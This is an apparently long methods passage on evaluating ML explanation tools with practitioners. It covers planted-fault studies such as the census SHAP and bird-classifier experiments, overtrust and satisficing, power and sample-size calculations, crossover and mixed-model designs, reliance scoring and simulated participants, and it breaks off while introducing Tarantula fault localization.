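| The tool helps experienced model developers | People who have recently debugged models in their work | Pre-task with a different fault, plus an account of a recent case |
| The tool improves release decisions in a specialist field | The people who make those decisions, including the domain experts they normally consult | Domain knowledge and experience of similar decisions |
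| Practitioners prefer the tool to their present one | Practitioners who use the present tool and others who use neither | Use of similar tools, with ratings reported separately for each group |
| The tool helps some practitioners more than others | People from the whole range of familiarity, in far larger numbers than for an average effect | Knowledge test or pre-task before random assignment |

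## Observing practitioners as they use the tool

A score from a planted-fault task shows how many participants found the fault, but not what the others did instead. They may have misread the chart, noticed something odd and explained it away, or never opened the right display. To find out, researchers have to watch practitioners use the tool and ask them what they are thinking.

### Contextual inquiry, thinking aloud and design probes

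In a contextual inquiry, the researcher observes people doing their own work, usually where they normally do it, and asks questions along the way. For a debugging tool, the researcher would sit beside a developer who is checking a real model. Some researchers bring a prepared model instead, so that every participant works with the same faults. This makes the sessions easier to compare, but participants don't know the data as well as their own.

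In a think-aloud session, participants say what they are looking at, what they expect and what they conclude. If someone says "this bar is the longest, so age must be the fault", researchers can spot a misreading they would have missed if they had seen only a correct answer. But talking can slow people down or make them more careful than usual, so their times are hard to compare with those of people working in silence. If a participant goes quiet, "please keep talking" is a safer reminder than "what do you make of the background?", which could give away the fault.

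A design probe is a prototype that researchers build mainly to learn what people would do with it. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, cite three goals for a probe: to learn about the users and how they use the technology, to test it in the field, and to inspire ideas for new tools. They put their probe's many functions in separate tabs with no fixed order, because a set order would have made it hard to see which explanations practitioners choose for themselves.

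In all three methods, researchers typically record sound and the screen, note which displays people open, and transcribe what they say. They then code the transcripts by attaching short labels, such as "trusts the chart because the tool is popular", to passages and grouping the labels into themes. In *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues, 2024), two people coded ten interviews. They coded one transcript together and five more separately, then discussed their disagreements and merged their definitions before coding the rest. They agreed on 77.3% of the themes at the halfway meeting and 80.3% at the end.

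Raw agreement can be misleading when a label is rare. Suppose two coders each mark 10% of answers as "suspicious of the model". Even if they chose the answers at random, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Coders who agreed on 94% of these answers would have a kappa of (0.94 − 0.82)/0.18 ≈ 0.67. A high kappa means that both people applied the labels in the same way, but they could still share the same misunderstanding of what participants meant.

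### Eleven data scientists and six common problems

For *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) first interviewed six data scientists about problems in their daily work. They identified six common issues from the answers and built them into a notebook, an interactive document for running code and seeing the results. The notebook contained census data from 1994, a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, an explanation tool and ten questions. Four questions were about the charts in general, and the other six each dealt with one of the issues.

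Eleven data scientists at a large technology company took part. Five used SHAP, and six used a generalized additive model, which displays one curve per feature. They read a short tutorial and explored the notebook on their own before answering questions. The researchers gave credit for an issue if the answer to the relevant question showed any sign of confusion, suspicion or a wish for more testing.

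| Issue | What the researchers did | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Replaced the ages of 10% of high earners with 38, the average, which made predictions jump at that age | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Gave federal employees three different labels with the same meaning | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Included education twice, as a category and as a number | 3 of 11 |
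| Arbitrary categories | Sorted weekly working hours into four broad bands | 3 of 11 |
| Changes over time | Asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work well today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few examples | Asked how to improve the model, given explanations of 20 wrong predictions | 8 of 11 |

Participants noticed 2.5 of the six issues on average (the counts in the table give 2.6), yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Even 2.5 is generous, because the last two issues account for 18 of the 29 successes, and participants did not need the charts to notice either one. The question about 1994 data practically contains its own answer. For the four faults in the data itself, participants succeeded in only 11 of 44 attempts, although the questions had directed them to the right features.

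Some participants saw the symptom and dismissed it. One noticed that age 38 had the strongest positive influence on income and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another compared SHAP's chart for age with a statistical test of averages, found that the results matched, and gave the highest possible confidence ratings. But if the test used the altered ages, as it almost certainly did, its results would have matched the chart whether or not the ages were right.

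Others trusted the tools because they were popular. One admitted to not fully understanding SHAP values but assumed that such a widely used package must show them for a reason. Two participants instead largely stopped relying on their tool, one after failing to work out how SHAP calculated its scores. Someone who trusts a chart too much and someone who gives up on it can both miss the same fault, so a task score alone would not distinguish them, even though they need different help.

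### The survey of 197 practitioners

To see how common these problems were, Kaur and colleagues surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data, models and tools. Respondents could not explore the notebook themselves, so they saw the results of commands that earlier participants had run. About half saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important, and vice versa.

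Respondents who saw the altered charts had less confidence that the model was reasonable, so they must have paid some attention to the content. But they were just as confident as the others that the explanations were reasonable, and just as unlikely to mention suspicions. They also rated the model just as ready for deployment, and about two-thirds of respondents across all groups gave it a high rating. Many relied on intuition or on the model's accuracy, and some made up stories to fit whatever the charts showed.

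The model had the same planted faults in both groups, so a careful respondent had reason not to deploy it even after seeing the normal charts. The survey can show that many people were willing to deploy a faulty model despite having an explanation tool, but it had no group without charts, so it can't show whether the tool made them more willing.

Respondents also described what the axes of each chart represented. One axis always showed a score, such as a feature's SHAP value. Three researchers classified the descriptions of this axis:

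| Description of the score axis | Local explanation | Chart of one feature | Global explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Accurate but incomplete | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43% | 48.2% |
| Wrong | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48% |

Someone who only repeated the title may have understood more than they wrote, particularly towards the end of a survey that took 44 minutes on average. The wrong answers are more worrying, because respondents often thought the scores were the model's predictions or the true labels. A developer who believed this could read a score near zero as a prediction of low income, when it means only that the feature made little difference.

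People using the additive model read the charts more accurately than people using SHAP and found the task less demanding. The two tools had different chart designs and explained different models, so it isn't clear how much of the difference is due to Shapley scores.

### Experience and the jump at age 38

Respondents who had used machine learning for longer, or used it more in their daily work, were better at reading the charts. Those with longer experience, and those who read the charts better, also tended to give the model lower ratings for deployment. The lower ratings are encouraging because the model was faulty, but these analyses were exploratory, unlike the main comparisons, which Kaur and colleagues had registered in advance.

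Some of the relationships were also weak. Experience had a correlation of −0.27 with confidence in the model and −0.17 with confidence in the explanations. These correlations account for only about 7% and 3% of the variation, though the researchers call both strong. The researchers did not test whether experience changed how people responded to the altered charts. Experienced respondents may be more cautious about deploying any model, whatever tool they have.

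Two respondents differed sharply from the overall pattern. One, with only two months' experience of machine learning, worried about the jump in predictions around ages 35 to 39, while another, with four years' experience, saw no "red flags". The more experienced respondent had seen altered charts, which makes the comparison less fair, but someone else in the same group asked what was happening with the 37- and 38-year-olds, so the jump was visible in those charts too.

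The novice noticed the jump but misidentified its cause, attributing it to a boom in one group of people, who would soon be older than 39. The jump appeared because the researchers had filled in missing ages with the average. A developer who acted on the novice's theory might have collected newer data and filled in its missing ages the same way. Researchers should therefore record separately whether a participant noticed something odd, identified the cause and proposed a repair that would work.

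### A bird classifier with visible errors

Balayn and colleagues judged explanation tools more favourably. They designed their probe by interviewing practitioners, who commented on increasingly detailed mock-ups. Then 18 practitioners used the finished version for an hour each. Six had developed at most one image model, five had up to four years' experience with such models, and seven had more.

In the task, an intern left behind a classifier for ten species of bird. Participants had to decide whether the company could deploy it and, if not, what to improve. The researchers planted faults through their choice of training pictures. For example, all the training pictures of Gila woodpeckers contained a cactus, and no others did, so the model learned to identify the species by the cactus. It also learned to recognize pine grosbeaks by the males' red colour, and it confused the yellow females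 with goldfinches.

The probe included a table of which species the model confused, SmoothGrad maps of single pictures, and lists of the features the model seemed to use for each species. Crowd workers had named these features, such as "cactus", by describing the highlighted parts of pictures. Participants could also search for a feature or open a short guide to what a bird expert would look for. They thought aloud while the researchers noted which displays they used.

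A participant earned one point for identifying a fault and a suitable repair, or half a point for describing the fault well without a suitable repair. Participants found an average of 3.5 faults with repairs, and the best found seven. The researchers considered two-thirds of the 18 participants successful, although the paper sets no threshold for success.

The observations show why several kinds of explanation can help. Some participants learned from the overall list that the model associated red with pine grosbeaks. They then looked at the one American goldfinch that the model had mistaken for a grosbeak and found that the picture's brightness had made the bird look reddish. The list did not mention brightness, and the picture alone would not have shown how much the model relied on red in general.

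Others settled on the wrong fault, or on one too vague to repair. One participant concluded from a few pictures that the model relied too much on colour, then looked at other species and took them as confirmation. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that fits what one already believes. The participant never worked out which colours and species were the problem, or looked for other faults. Some participants formed a wrong theory from a few maps and proposed a repair without checking further. Others assumed that whatever the map highlighted in a correctly classified picture must be a good feature, which in the woodpecker example would mean accepting the cactus as a good feature.

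Few participants questioned the tool itself. Two asked how the probe computed the maps, and four doubted whether the feature lists were faithful to the model. Every tab still received an average usefulness rating of at least 4 out of 7.

The reported success rate probably overstates what participants would have achieved alone, because the researchers discussed four specific failures with each of them after letting them explore. Participants rarely considered that the model might be right for the wrong reasons until someone prompted them. The charts of the results also leave out three of the seven most experienced participants, each of whom found fewer than two faults. These three did not want to search for faults by examining the model's features, so leaving them out removes some of the clearest evidence that the tool did not suit everyone.

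### Why the two studies reached different verdicts

| | Census model | Bird classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | One method per participant, shown as charts in a notebook | Maps, feature lists, error table, search and bird guide |
| Task | Answer ten questions about the data and model | Decide whether the model can be deployed and what to improve |
| Faults | Mostly errors in preparing the data, with little effect on test accuracy | Misleading or incomplete features, many of which caused visible errors |
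| Help from researchers | Questions about the affected features | Free exploration, then discussion of four failures |
| Credit | Any confusion, suspicion or wish for more testing | A described fault, with full credit only for a suitable repair |
| Average result | 2.5 of 6 issues | 3.5 faults with repairs |
| Group without explanations | No | No |

The study with the more lenient scoring rule had the less favourable result, so scoring doesn't explain the difference. The two averages also aren't on the same scale, because the bird classifier had no fixed list of six faults.

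The task probably matters more. Participants debugging the bird classifier were told that it was unfinished and asked what needed improving, so they expected to find faults. They could also start from the error table, by picking two species that the model confused and investigating why. Most of the questions about the census model were about how a feature related to income, and participants could answer them by reading the chart correctly, without wondering whether the pattern was genuine. The census model's test accuracy was about 90%, and the jump in the chart was the only sign of the missing ages.

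The two studies agree fairly well on faults that cause no visible errors. Few of the data scientists questioned the altered ages, and few of the participants examining birds questioned correct predictions unless prompted. The more favourable conclusion is based largely on faults that had already produced wrong answers or that the researchers had brought up.

The variety of explanations in the bird study may have helped too, but neither study can show this. Participants could have found some of the faults from the error table, the pictures and the bird guide alone. Balayn and colleagues report that people suggested more precise repairs with the probe than in the earlier interviews, but the interviews used a different set-up.

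### Settling for a plausible answer

*Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) added the missing comparison group in an experiment with 119 practitioners. The researchers wanted to test an explanation for the overtrust that observers had seen. According to the theory of bounded rationality, people often settle for an answer that seems good enough (satisficing) because their time, attention and information are limited. A clear chart might encourage this by making a plausible answer easy to find.

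Participants answered five multiple-choice questions about the census data and a model. The control group had a notebook without built-in explanations and could write code or open hints. The other groups had charts from an additive model, SHAP charts, or an interactive tool (Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard or Google's What-If Tool).

| Participants had | Minutes on the questions | Correct answers | Reported effort (1 to 7) |
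|---|---|---|---|
| No built-in explanations | 19.7 | 59% | 4.2 |
| Additive model charts | 3.9 | 44% | 3.3 |
| SHAP charts | 4.6 | 42% | 3.5 |
| Explanation Dashboard | 3.3 | 41% | 4.5 |
| What-If Tool | 4.6 | 42% | 4.7 |

Two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so someone choosing at random would have scored 40% on average. The groups with explanation tools scored barely higher. They tended to choose options that looked plausible rather than answering at random. Interactive tools took more effort without improving accuracy, though the researchers had hoped they would make people think more carefully. Some participants found these tools overwhelming.

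Experience did not prevent satisficing. Participants who had used such tools for more hours were slightly less likely to choose the wrong answer that the chart made look obvious, but experience explained little of the variation. Participants who gave their set-up higher usability scores also put in less effort and opened fewer hints. More accurate participants tended to be less confident. A team that chose between these tools by usability and confidence ratings could easily pick one that leads people to stop too soon.

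The experiment is stronger evidence that ready-made explanations can harm decisions than the earlier observations were, but it has two weaknesses. For each question, the researchers had written one wrong answer to tempt people who only glanced at the charts, and control participants were probably less likely to choose it. Control participants could also see some explanations by opening hints, and they opened about three of the five on average. The comparison is therefore partly between people who received charts immediately and people who had to look for them. Writing code and reading documentation may have made the control group think harder, which would support the theory but would not show that developers are better off without any explanations.

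### What developers do with more information

Showing developers explanations that disagree might reduce their overconfidence. SHAP's software ranks features by the average size of their scores across the training data, which can hide large differences between individuals. Suppose feature A has a score of 5 for one person in ten and 0 for the others, while feature B has a score of 0.4 for everyone. The averages are 0.5 and 0.4, so A ranks first even though it matters for only one person in ten.

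In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) showed seven developers this standard ranking, then added three others. The added rankings ordered features by the full range of their scores, by that range without the extremes, and by how often a feature was among the three most important for an individual. The developers thought aloud as they described what the model had learned and how they would debug it. One researcher then coded the transcripts in three passes, looking for changes in the developers' answers, how they used the rankings, and what they thought of them.

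Five of the seven practitioners used disagreements between the rankings to look for new insights or faults. The standard ranking for an income model put capital gains third, but they were among the top three features for only 20% of people. One developer traced this to a few extreme values. Another, working with a health model, found a fault that nobody had planted. Some patients had a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which is hardly realistic and probably meant the value was missing or mistyped.

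Developers became less sure that they understood the model, as Okeson and colleagues had hoped. That is good if they were too confident before, but nobody scored their answers, so we can't tell whether they doubted the right things. Everyone also saw the single ranking first, so some of the doubt might have come from looking at the same model a second time. Several developers worried about the extra time, and one said it would be easy to skip the other rankings under pressure at work.

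Developers may also want different information depending on what they suspect. Training-data attribution traces a prediction to the examples a model learned from, usually by estimating how much the error on a test case would change if one of those examples were removed. None of the ten practitioners Nguyen and colleagues interviewed knew of this approach. The researchers then gave 31 model developers an interactive mock-up showing one misclassified bird and one wrong credit decision, and asked them to choose the most useful settings.

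The developers disagreed on what the tool should simulate. They chose removing examples in 38% of cases, giving examples more weight in 39% and changing labels in 23%. Their choices followed their theories about the error. Someone who thought the training data lacked variety, for instance, wanted to add examples and had little use for a list of examples to delete. Nobody chose to see only one training example, and 64% of the choices were for ten, the maximum, so the survey doesn't show how many they would have liked. The survey also didn't test whether the settings developers preferred in an unfamiliar mock-up helped them find the cause of the error.

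In a workplace, practitioners run into difficulties before they open a chart. *From Discovery to Adoption* (Ashtari, Mullins and colleagues, 2023) studied 18 practitioners who worked with text data at a large technology company. Their tasks varied, but they had nearly identical problems with explanation methods. They struggled to formulate the question they wanted to answer, they depended on colleagues during an investigation, and teams with different roles had no standard way of working. A session that gives one person a prepared model and a list of questions leaves out most of these problems.

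The researchers then showed early design probes to seven practitioners. They concluded that people who called themselves experts were better described as "perpetual intermediates", who could still benefit from regular help with explanation methods while they worked. A researcher who skips the tutorial for self-declared experts may therefore measure how well they guess what the charts mean.

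## Sample size, comparison and analysis

Watching a small group of practitioners can show how people go wrong with a tool, but it gives only a rough idea of how many would succeed. Balayn and colleagues considered two-thirds of their 18 participants successful, which is 12 people. Even if those 18 were a random sample of practitioners, the true success rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 44% and 84%. This is the 95% confidence interval from Wilson's formula, with $\hat p = 12/18$, $n = 18$ and $z = 1.96$:

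$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}} = \frac{0.773 \pm 0.243}{1.213} \approx 0.64 \pm 0.20.$$

Showing that developers do better with a tool than without it takes far more people, because both success rates are uncertain.

### How many developers a comparison needs

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 45% of developers find a planted fault with their ordinary tools and 70% find it with an explanation tool. A study's power is the probability that it will detect a real difference of this size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level, which means accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when the tool makes no difference. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

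$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.2475 + 0.21)}{0.0625} \approx 57.4,$$

so the study needs 58 developers per group, or 116 in total. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power.

With only 9 people per group, the same formula gives a detectable difference of $2.8 \times \sqrt{0.4575/9} \approx 0.63$, or 63 points. But 45% of developers already succeed without the tool, so no tool could add more than 55 points. The formula is rough for groups this small, partly because it keeps the variation fixed while the success rate changes. Fisher's exact test suits small groups better, but even if every developer with the tool found the fault, the study would have only about a 62% chance of reaching significance with that test. For the assumed improvement of 25 points, the chance is about 10%.

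A significant result from such a study would also overstate the effect. With 9 people per group, Fisher's test gives a significant result only if the groups differ by at least five people, or 56 percentage points, which is more than twice the true effect. *Bad Smells in Software Analytics Papers* (2018) therefore warns against treating a significant result as more impressive because the sample was small. It also advises researchers to decide in advance on the smallest effect that would matter. For a debugging tool, this might be the smallest improvement that would justify the time developers spend learning it.

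Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 user studies and found that 88.2% gave no reason for their sample size. About two-thirds of the papers nevertheless drew conclusions about people or users in general, and they found no evidence that papers with broader conclusions had larger samples.

### What it costs to test familiarity

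To find out whether the tool helps experienced developers more than inexperienced ones, researchers must estimate its effect in each group and subtract one from the other. Each estimate comes from half the participants, and the difference combines the errors of both. Its standard error is therefore twice that of the average effect, as *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) shows. Estimating the difference as precisely as the average effect takes four times as many participants.

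In the invented study, the tool adds 25 points on average. The sample needed to test familiarity depends on how that average is made up:

| Effect on experienced developers | Effect on inexperienced developers | Difference | Developers needed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 0 points | 50 points | about 116 |
| 37.5 points | 12.5 points | 25 points | about 460 |
| 31.25 points | 18.75 points | 12.5 points | about 1,840 |

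With the original 116 developers, a study would have only about 29% power to detect the 25-point difference in the second row. For the third row, the power would be 10%, and the estimates that reached significance would be more than three times too large on average.

This explains why the error-message experiment by Moraru and colleagues couldn't establish whether the longer message's benefit depended on skill. The message appeared to help skilled participants about 27 points more than less skilled ones. Reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about 350 people in the four groups being compared, but those groups had only 68.

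Many researchers test each group separately and report that the tool helped experienced developers significantly but not inexperienced ones. This doesn't show that the effects differ, since both groups could have improved by nearly the same amount, with one result just above the significance threshold and the other just below. A small study should report the estimated effect in each group, with its confidence interval, without concluding whether the effects differ.

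### One condition or both

In a between-person design, each developer works either with the tool or without it. In a within-person design, each does both, so researchers can compare people with themselves. *Why Within-Subject Designs Require Fewer Participants than Between-Subject Designs* (2016) gives the saving as

$$N_W = \frac{N_B(1-\rho)}{2},$$

where $N_B$ and $N_W$ are the total numbers of people needed in the between-person and within-person designs, and $\rho$ is the correlation between a person's two scores. If the scores are unrelated, the invented study needs 58 developers instead of 116. With a correlation of 0.5, it needs 29. The saving also applies to the test of familiarity, which would need about 115 people instead of 460. The formula assumes normally distributed scores, so it is only approximate when the score is whether someone found a fault.

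Participants who work both with and without the tool can't search for the same fault twice, so the second session needs a new one. By then, they may be better from practice or worse from fatigue. Researchers usually balance these effects with a crossover design, in which half the participants start with the tool and half start without it.

Carryover is harder to deal with. A developer who learns from the tool that a model relied on backgrounds may check backgrounds by hand in the next session, without the tool. This raises the score for that session and makes the tool's benefit look smaller. Varying the order of sessions between developers doesn't cancel this out, because those who start without the tool may learn nothing comparable. Waiting between sessions, as medical researchers do to let a drug leave the body, doesn't help either, because developers will still know what to look for.

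*Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* (Frattini, Fucci and Vegas, 2024) examined 67 crossover experiments from papers that cited the standard guidelines for analysing them. The guidelines cover four threats: practice or fatigue, the order of conditions, differences between people, and carryover. Across the 67 experiments, researchers completely ignored 47% of these threats and included only 24% in their statistical models. They modelled carryover in only two experiments and did not fully follow the guidelines in any.

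A between-person design is therefore safer for a tool that teaches people what kind of fault to look for. If researchers use a crossover, they should also report the first session separately, since carryover can't have affected it. But with 29 people, that comparison has only about 14 per group.

### When people and faults both vary

If each developer looks for several faults, the results depend on who took part and which faults the researchers chose. A mixed model accounts for both:

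$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = b_0 + b_1T_{ij} + b_2S_{ij} + u_i + w_j + v_jT_{ij}.$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability that developer $i$ finds fault $j$. $T_{ij}$ is 1 if the developer has the tool, and $S_{ij}$ is 1 in the second session. The term $u_i$ is the developer's skill, and $w_j$ is how easy the fault is to find. The last term lets the tool help more with some faults than others. The model treats the developers and faults as samples from larger populations, so $b_1$ estimates the tool's effect for people and faults that were not in the study.

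Leaving the terms for faults out of the analysis can produce false positives. Suppose developers happen to get an easy fault with the tool and a hard one without it. Adding more developers only makes it more certain that the first fault is easier, but a simple test would count the difference as an effect of the tool. According to *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019), the rate of false positives can approach 100% as the number of participants grows.

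The number of faults also limits how precise the result can be. If a tool's effect varies between faults with a standard deviation $\tau$, then with $k$ faults and $n$ developers the uncertainty of the average effect is roughly

$$\text{variance} \approx \frac{\tau^2}{k} + \frac{c}{n},$$

where $c$ depends on the design. More developers reduce only the second term. Suppose $\tau$ is 20 points and the study has four faults. Even with unlimited developers, the standard error would be $20/\sqrt{4} = 10$ points, and the tool would need an average effect of about 28 points to be detected reliably. With 16 faults, 14 points would be enough. For an online experiment on language production, *Assessing effect sizes, variability, and power in the on-line study of language production* (2024) found that 96 participants gave less than 60% power with 20 items, while 45 participants gave more than 80% with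 90 items.

No developer has time to look for 90 faults, but different developers can work on different ones. Researchers could prepare 12 faults and give each person two or three. A study with a single fault can show that a tool helps people find that fault, but not how much the effect would vary with other faults. In Vessey's experiment, for example, skill mattered much more with one fault than with the other. The fraud study by Amarasinghe and colleagues had many cases but few people. Three analysts judged thousands of purchases, which provides a lot of evidence about those three but very little about how analysts differ in general.

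### Scoring reliance on advice

A tool will sometimes point to a harmless feature, so researchers need to know whether developers accept good advice and reject bad advice. Participants usually give an answer, see the tool's advice, and then give a final answer. Only cases where the first answer and the advice disagree are informative, because when they agree, researchers can't tell whether the participant used the advice.

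*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) scores the two abilities separately. Relative AI reliance is the share of right advice that participants accept after a wrong first answer. Relative self-reliance is the share of wrong advice they reject after a right first answer. In this invented example, three developers each disagree with the tool 20 times, and the tool is right in 15 of those cases:

| Developer | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Advice followed overall | Correct final answers |
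|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 15 of 15 (100%) | 0 of 5 (0%) | 100% | 75% |
| Judges each case | 11 of 15 (73%) | 4 of 5 (80%) | 60% | 75% |
| Rejects everything | 0 of 15 (0%) | 5 of 5 (100%) | 0% | 25% |

The first two developers are equally accurate, but the first needs to learn to question the tool, while the second needs to learn to reject less of its good advice. Accuracy also matters, and *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people's results with those of the human alone, the AI alone and the best possible combination of the two. Across these 20 cases, the developer who judged each case did no better than the tool alone.

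A score based on only five pieces of wrong advice changes by 20 points with each one. Experienced developers give fewer wrong first answers, so their score for accepting right advice comes from fewer and probably harder cases and is difficult to compare with beginners' scores. Asking for a first answer also makes people think before they see the tool, which they may not do at work. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adds that right advice can come with a wrong explanation, or the reverse. A developer who accepts a correct verdict of "faulty" because of a misleading map would count as a success but might then repair the wrong thing.

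### Preregistration and null results

Researchers who can choose among several measures, groups and reasons for excluding participants can often find a comparison that favours their tool. Preregistration limits this by having them publish the hypotheses, sample size, main measure, exclusion rules and planned analysis before collecting data. For a debugging study, the plan should also state which answers will count as finding each fault. *Open Science in Software Engineering* (2019) describes a further step, the registered report, in which reviewers assess the plan before the study begins. If they accept it and the researchers follow it, the journal publishes the paper whatever the result.

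A null result, meaning no significant difference, doesn't prove that the tool is unhelpful, though it is easy to misread that way. Suppose that in the invented study with 9 people per group, four succeed without the tool and six succeed with it. The 95% interval for the tool's effect runs from about −20 to +55 percentage points. The tool could be harmful or extremely useful, so the study doesn't establish whether it helps.

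Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, provide a good model for reporting such results. They had 200 online participants predict the decisions of a simulated AI from highlighted parts of a curve. The highlighting overlapped with the part that really determined the decision by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Before collecting data, the researchers chose 10 percentage points, or two extra errors in 20 predictions, as the smallest drop in accuracy they would treat as important. They then tested both whether accuracy had fallen and whether they could rule out a drop of that size. Two of their comparisons found no significant drop, but they led to different conclusions:

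| Overlap compared | Change in accuracy | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% against 100% | −6.6 points | −14.8 to +1.7 | Inconclusive |
| 55% against 70% | −1.9 points | −7.0 to +3.2 | No meaningful difference |

The first comparison was inconclusive partly because participants' scores varied more than expected. Baer and colleagues had planned for a standard deviation of 17.3 points, but with fully correct explanations it was 23.7, because some participants learned the rule and others scored close to chance. Developers may well divide in the same way over a new tool, so estimating the variation from a pilot is better than assuming a typical value.

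Small studies also can't show that a tool is useless, because ruling out a worthwhile benefit can take even more people than detecting one. If a tool had no effect on the 45% success rate, a study would need about 300 developers per group to show that it adds less than 10 percentage points.

### Too few practitioners

Lay participants are easy to find. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) calculated that it needed 53 people in each of six conditions, and recruited 320 through an online panel, most of whom reported little familiarity with AI. Experiments in software engineering typically have 10 to 30 participants, according to *Comprehension vs. Adoption* (2026). The crossover experiments that Frattini and colleagues reviewed had a median of 21 participants, mostly students.

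One solution is to run the same experiment in several places and combine the results. *Comprehension vs. Adoption* did this with groups of 21, 8 and 21 people. Several companies could test one tool with the same faults and scoring rules, even if none could spare more than ten developers. This requires teams to share their data, which many don't. For half of the 48 publications that Frattini and colleagues studied, the data had never been available or the link no longer worked.

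Researchers can also get more information from each developer by counting how many of several faults they find, instead of recording whether they find a single one. Another way is to give each developer a task beforehand and subtract the part of the final score that it predicts. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.6, this removes 36% of the variance ($0.6^2$) and reduces the required sample by about the same proportion.

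### Simulated users

Practitioners' time is too scarce to spend on explanations that don't contain the answer. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) proposed first screening explanations with simulated users, a method they call SimEvals. Researchers generate many examples of what a participant would see, each labelled with the right answer. They train a machine-learning model on some of these examples and test it on the rest. If the model can't learn to answer correctly from an explanation, that explanation is a poor candidate for a study with people.

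One of their tests used a fault from the census study by Kaur and colleagues, in which the average age had replaced the ages of some high earners. The simulated user had to tell whether a model's training data contained this fault. The researchers then gave the same task to crowd workers, 20 for each kind of explanation:

| Information given, for 1,000 people in the data | Simulated user correct | Crowd workers correct |
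|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 100% | 67% |
| Additive model | 100% | 64% |
| LIME | 76% | 48% |
| Predictions only | 67% | 41% |

The simulation correctly predicted that SHAP and the additive model would be the most useful, but it greatly overestimated how well people would do. It also showed that too few examples would make the task much harder. With SHAP scores for one person, the simulated user was right only 63% of the time, so the researchers gave the crowd workers charts covering 1,000 people. In another task, users had to judge whether raising a feature's value would raise the model's output. LIME worked best for both the simulated user (almost 100%) and crowd workers (69%), while crowd workers with SHAP did no better than guessing.

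A high score shows only that the explanation contains information that a model trained on many labelled examples can use. Chen and colleagues don't try to simulate human biases, and they advise researchers to ignore small differences between explanations. A low score isn't conclusive either, because a developer may have domain knowledge that the simulated user lacks.

The only check of simulated users against professionals is less convincing. Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, simulated the fraud study by Amarasinghe and colleagues. As with the real analysts, none of the three kinds of explanation clearly improved the simulated users' decisions. But the intervals were wide, so the results match only in showing no clear effect. On individual purchases, the simulated users predicted the analysts' decisions no better than the fraud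 model's risk score did.

Other researchers use language models as participants, often called silicon participants. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated an experiment on two kinds of explanation, in which people had judged whether drivers were over the alcohol limit or whether a chemical was safe. The best of seven language models reproduced six of the nine statistical results. The models did best at predicting the AI's output and worst at reporting confidence. The results also depended on the model, whether it could see its earlier answers, and how the researchers combined repeated runs. A team that tried all these settings could easily find a combination that gave the answer it wanted. The original experiment may also have been in the models' training data. *ConSim* (2025) cites this study as support for using language models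 to compare explanations on a large scale, but acknowledges that they don't replace human participants.

Evidence on simulated participants from outside explanation research is mixed. *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (2026) cites a project in which language models reproduced about 75% of 156 experiments in psychology and management. In *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), researchers matched 176 simulated participants one-to-one with real people, and the model overestimated how well its own rewriting of news articles would work. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes how simulated participants can also be unrealistically accurate, and *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) cites evidence that their choices vary less than people's. Sample sizes calculated from a simulation that overestimates the effect or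 underestimates the variation will be too small.

None of these checks involved developers looking for faults in a model. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) would require simulated answers to fit the person described, such as a junior or senior developer, and to show the same patterns as comparable human data. Little such data exists for debugging with explanation tools. Language models are more useful for piloting the study materials. For example, they can help find an ambiguous question, or a briefing that gives away the fault, before a developer spends an hour on the task.

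## What experiments with software developers found

Research on ordinary software is the best guide to how developers use a tool's hints. Researchers there met the same problem earlier with fault localization tools, which they usually compared by how high each one ranked the faulty line. They assumed that a developer who looked at that line would recognize the fault, but few checked. In *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?*, Parnin and Orso (2011) reviewed 30 years of work on debugging tools and found only a handful of experiments with programmers, involving fewer than 100 people in total.

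### How a tool ranks suspicious lines

Many fault localization tools need only a set of tests and a record of which lines each test runs. A line that runs mostly in failing tests is more suspicious than one that runs mostly in passing tests. Tarantula, a method from 2002, gives line $s$ the score

$$\text{suspiciousness}(s) = \frac{f_s/F}{f_s/F + p_s/P},$$

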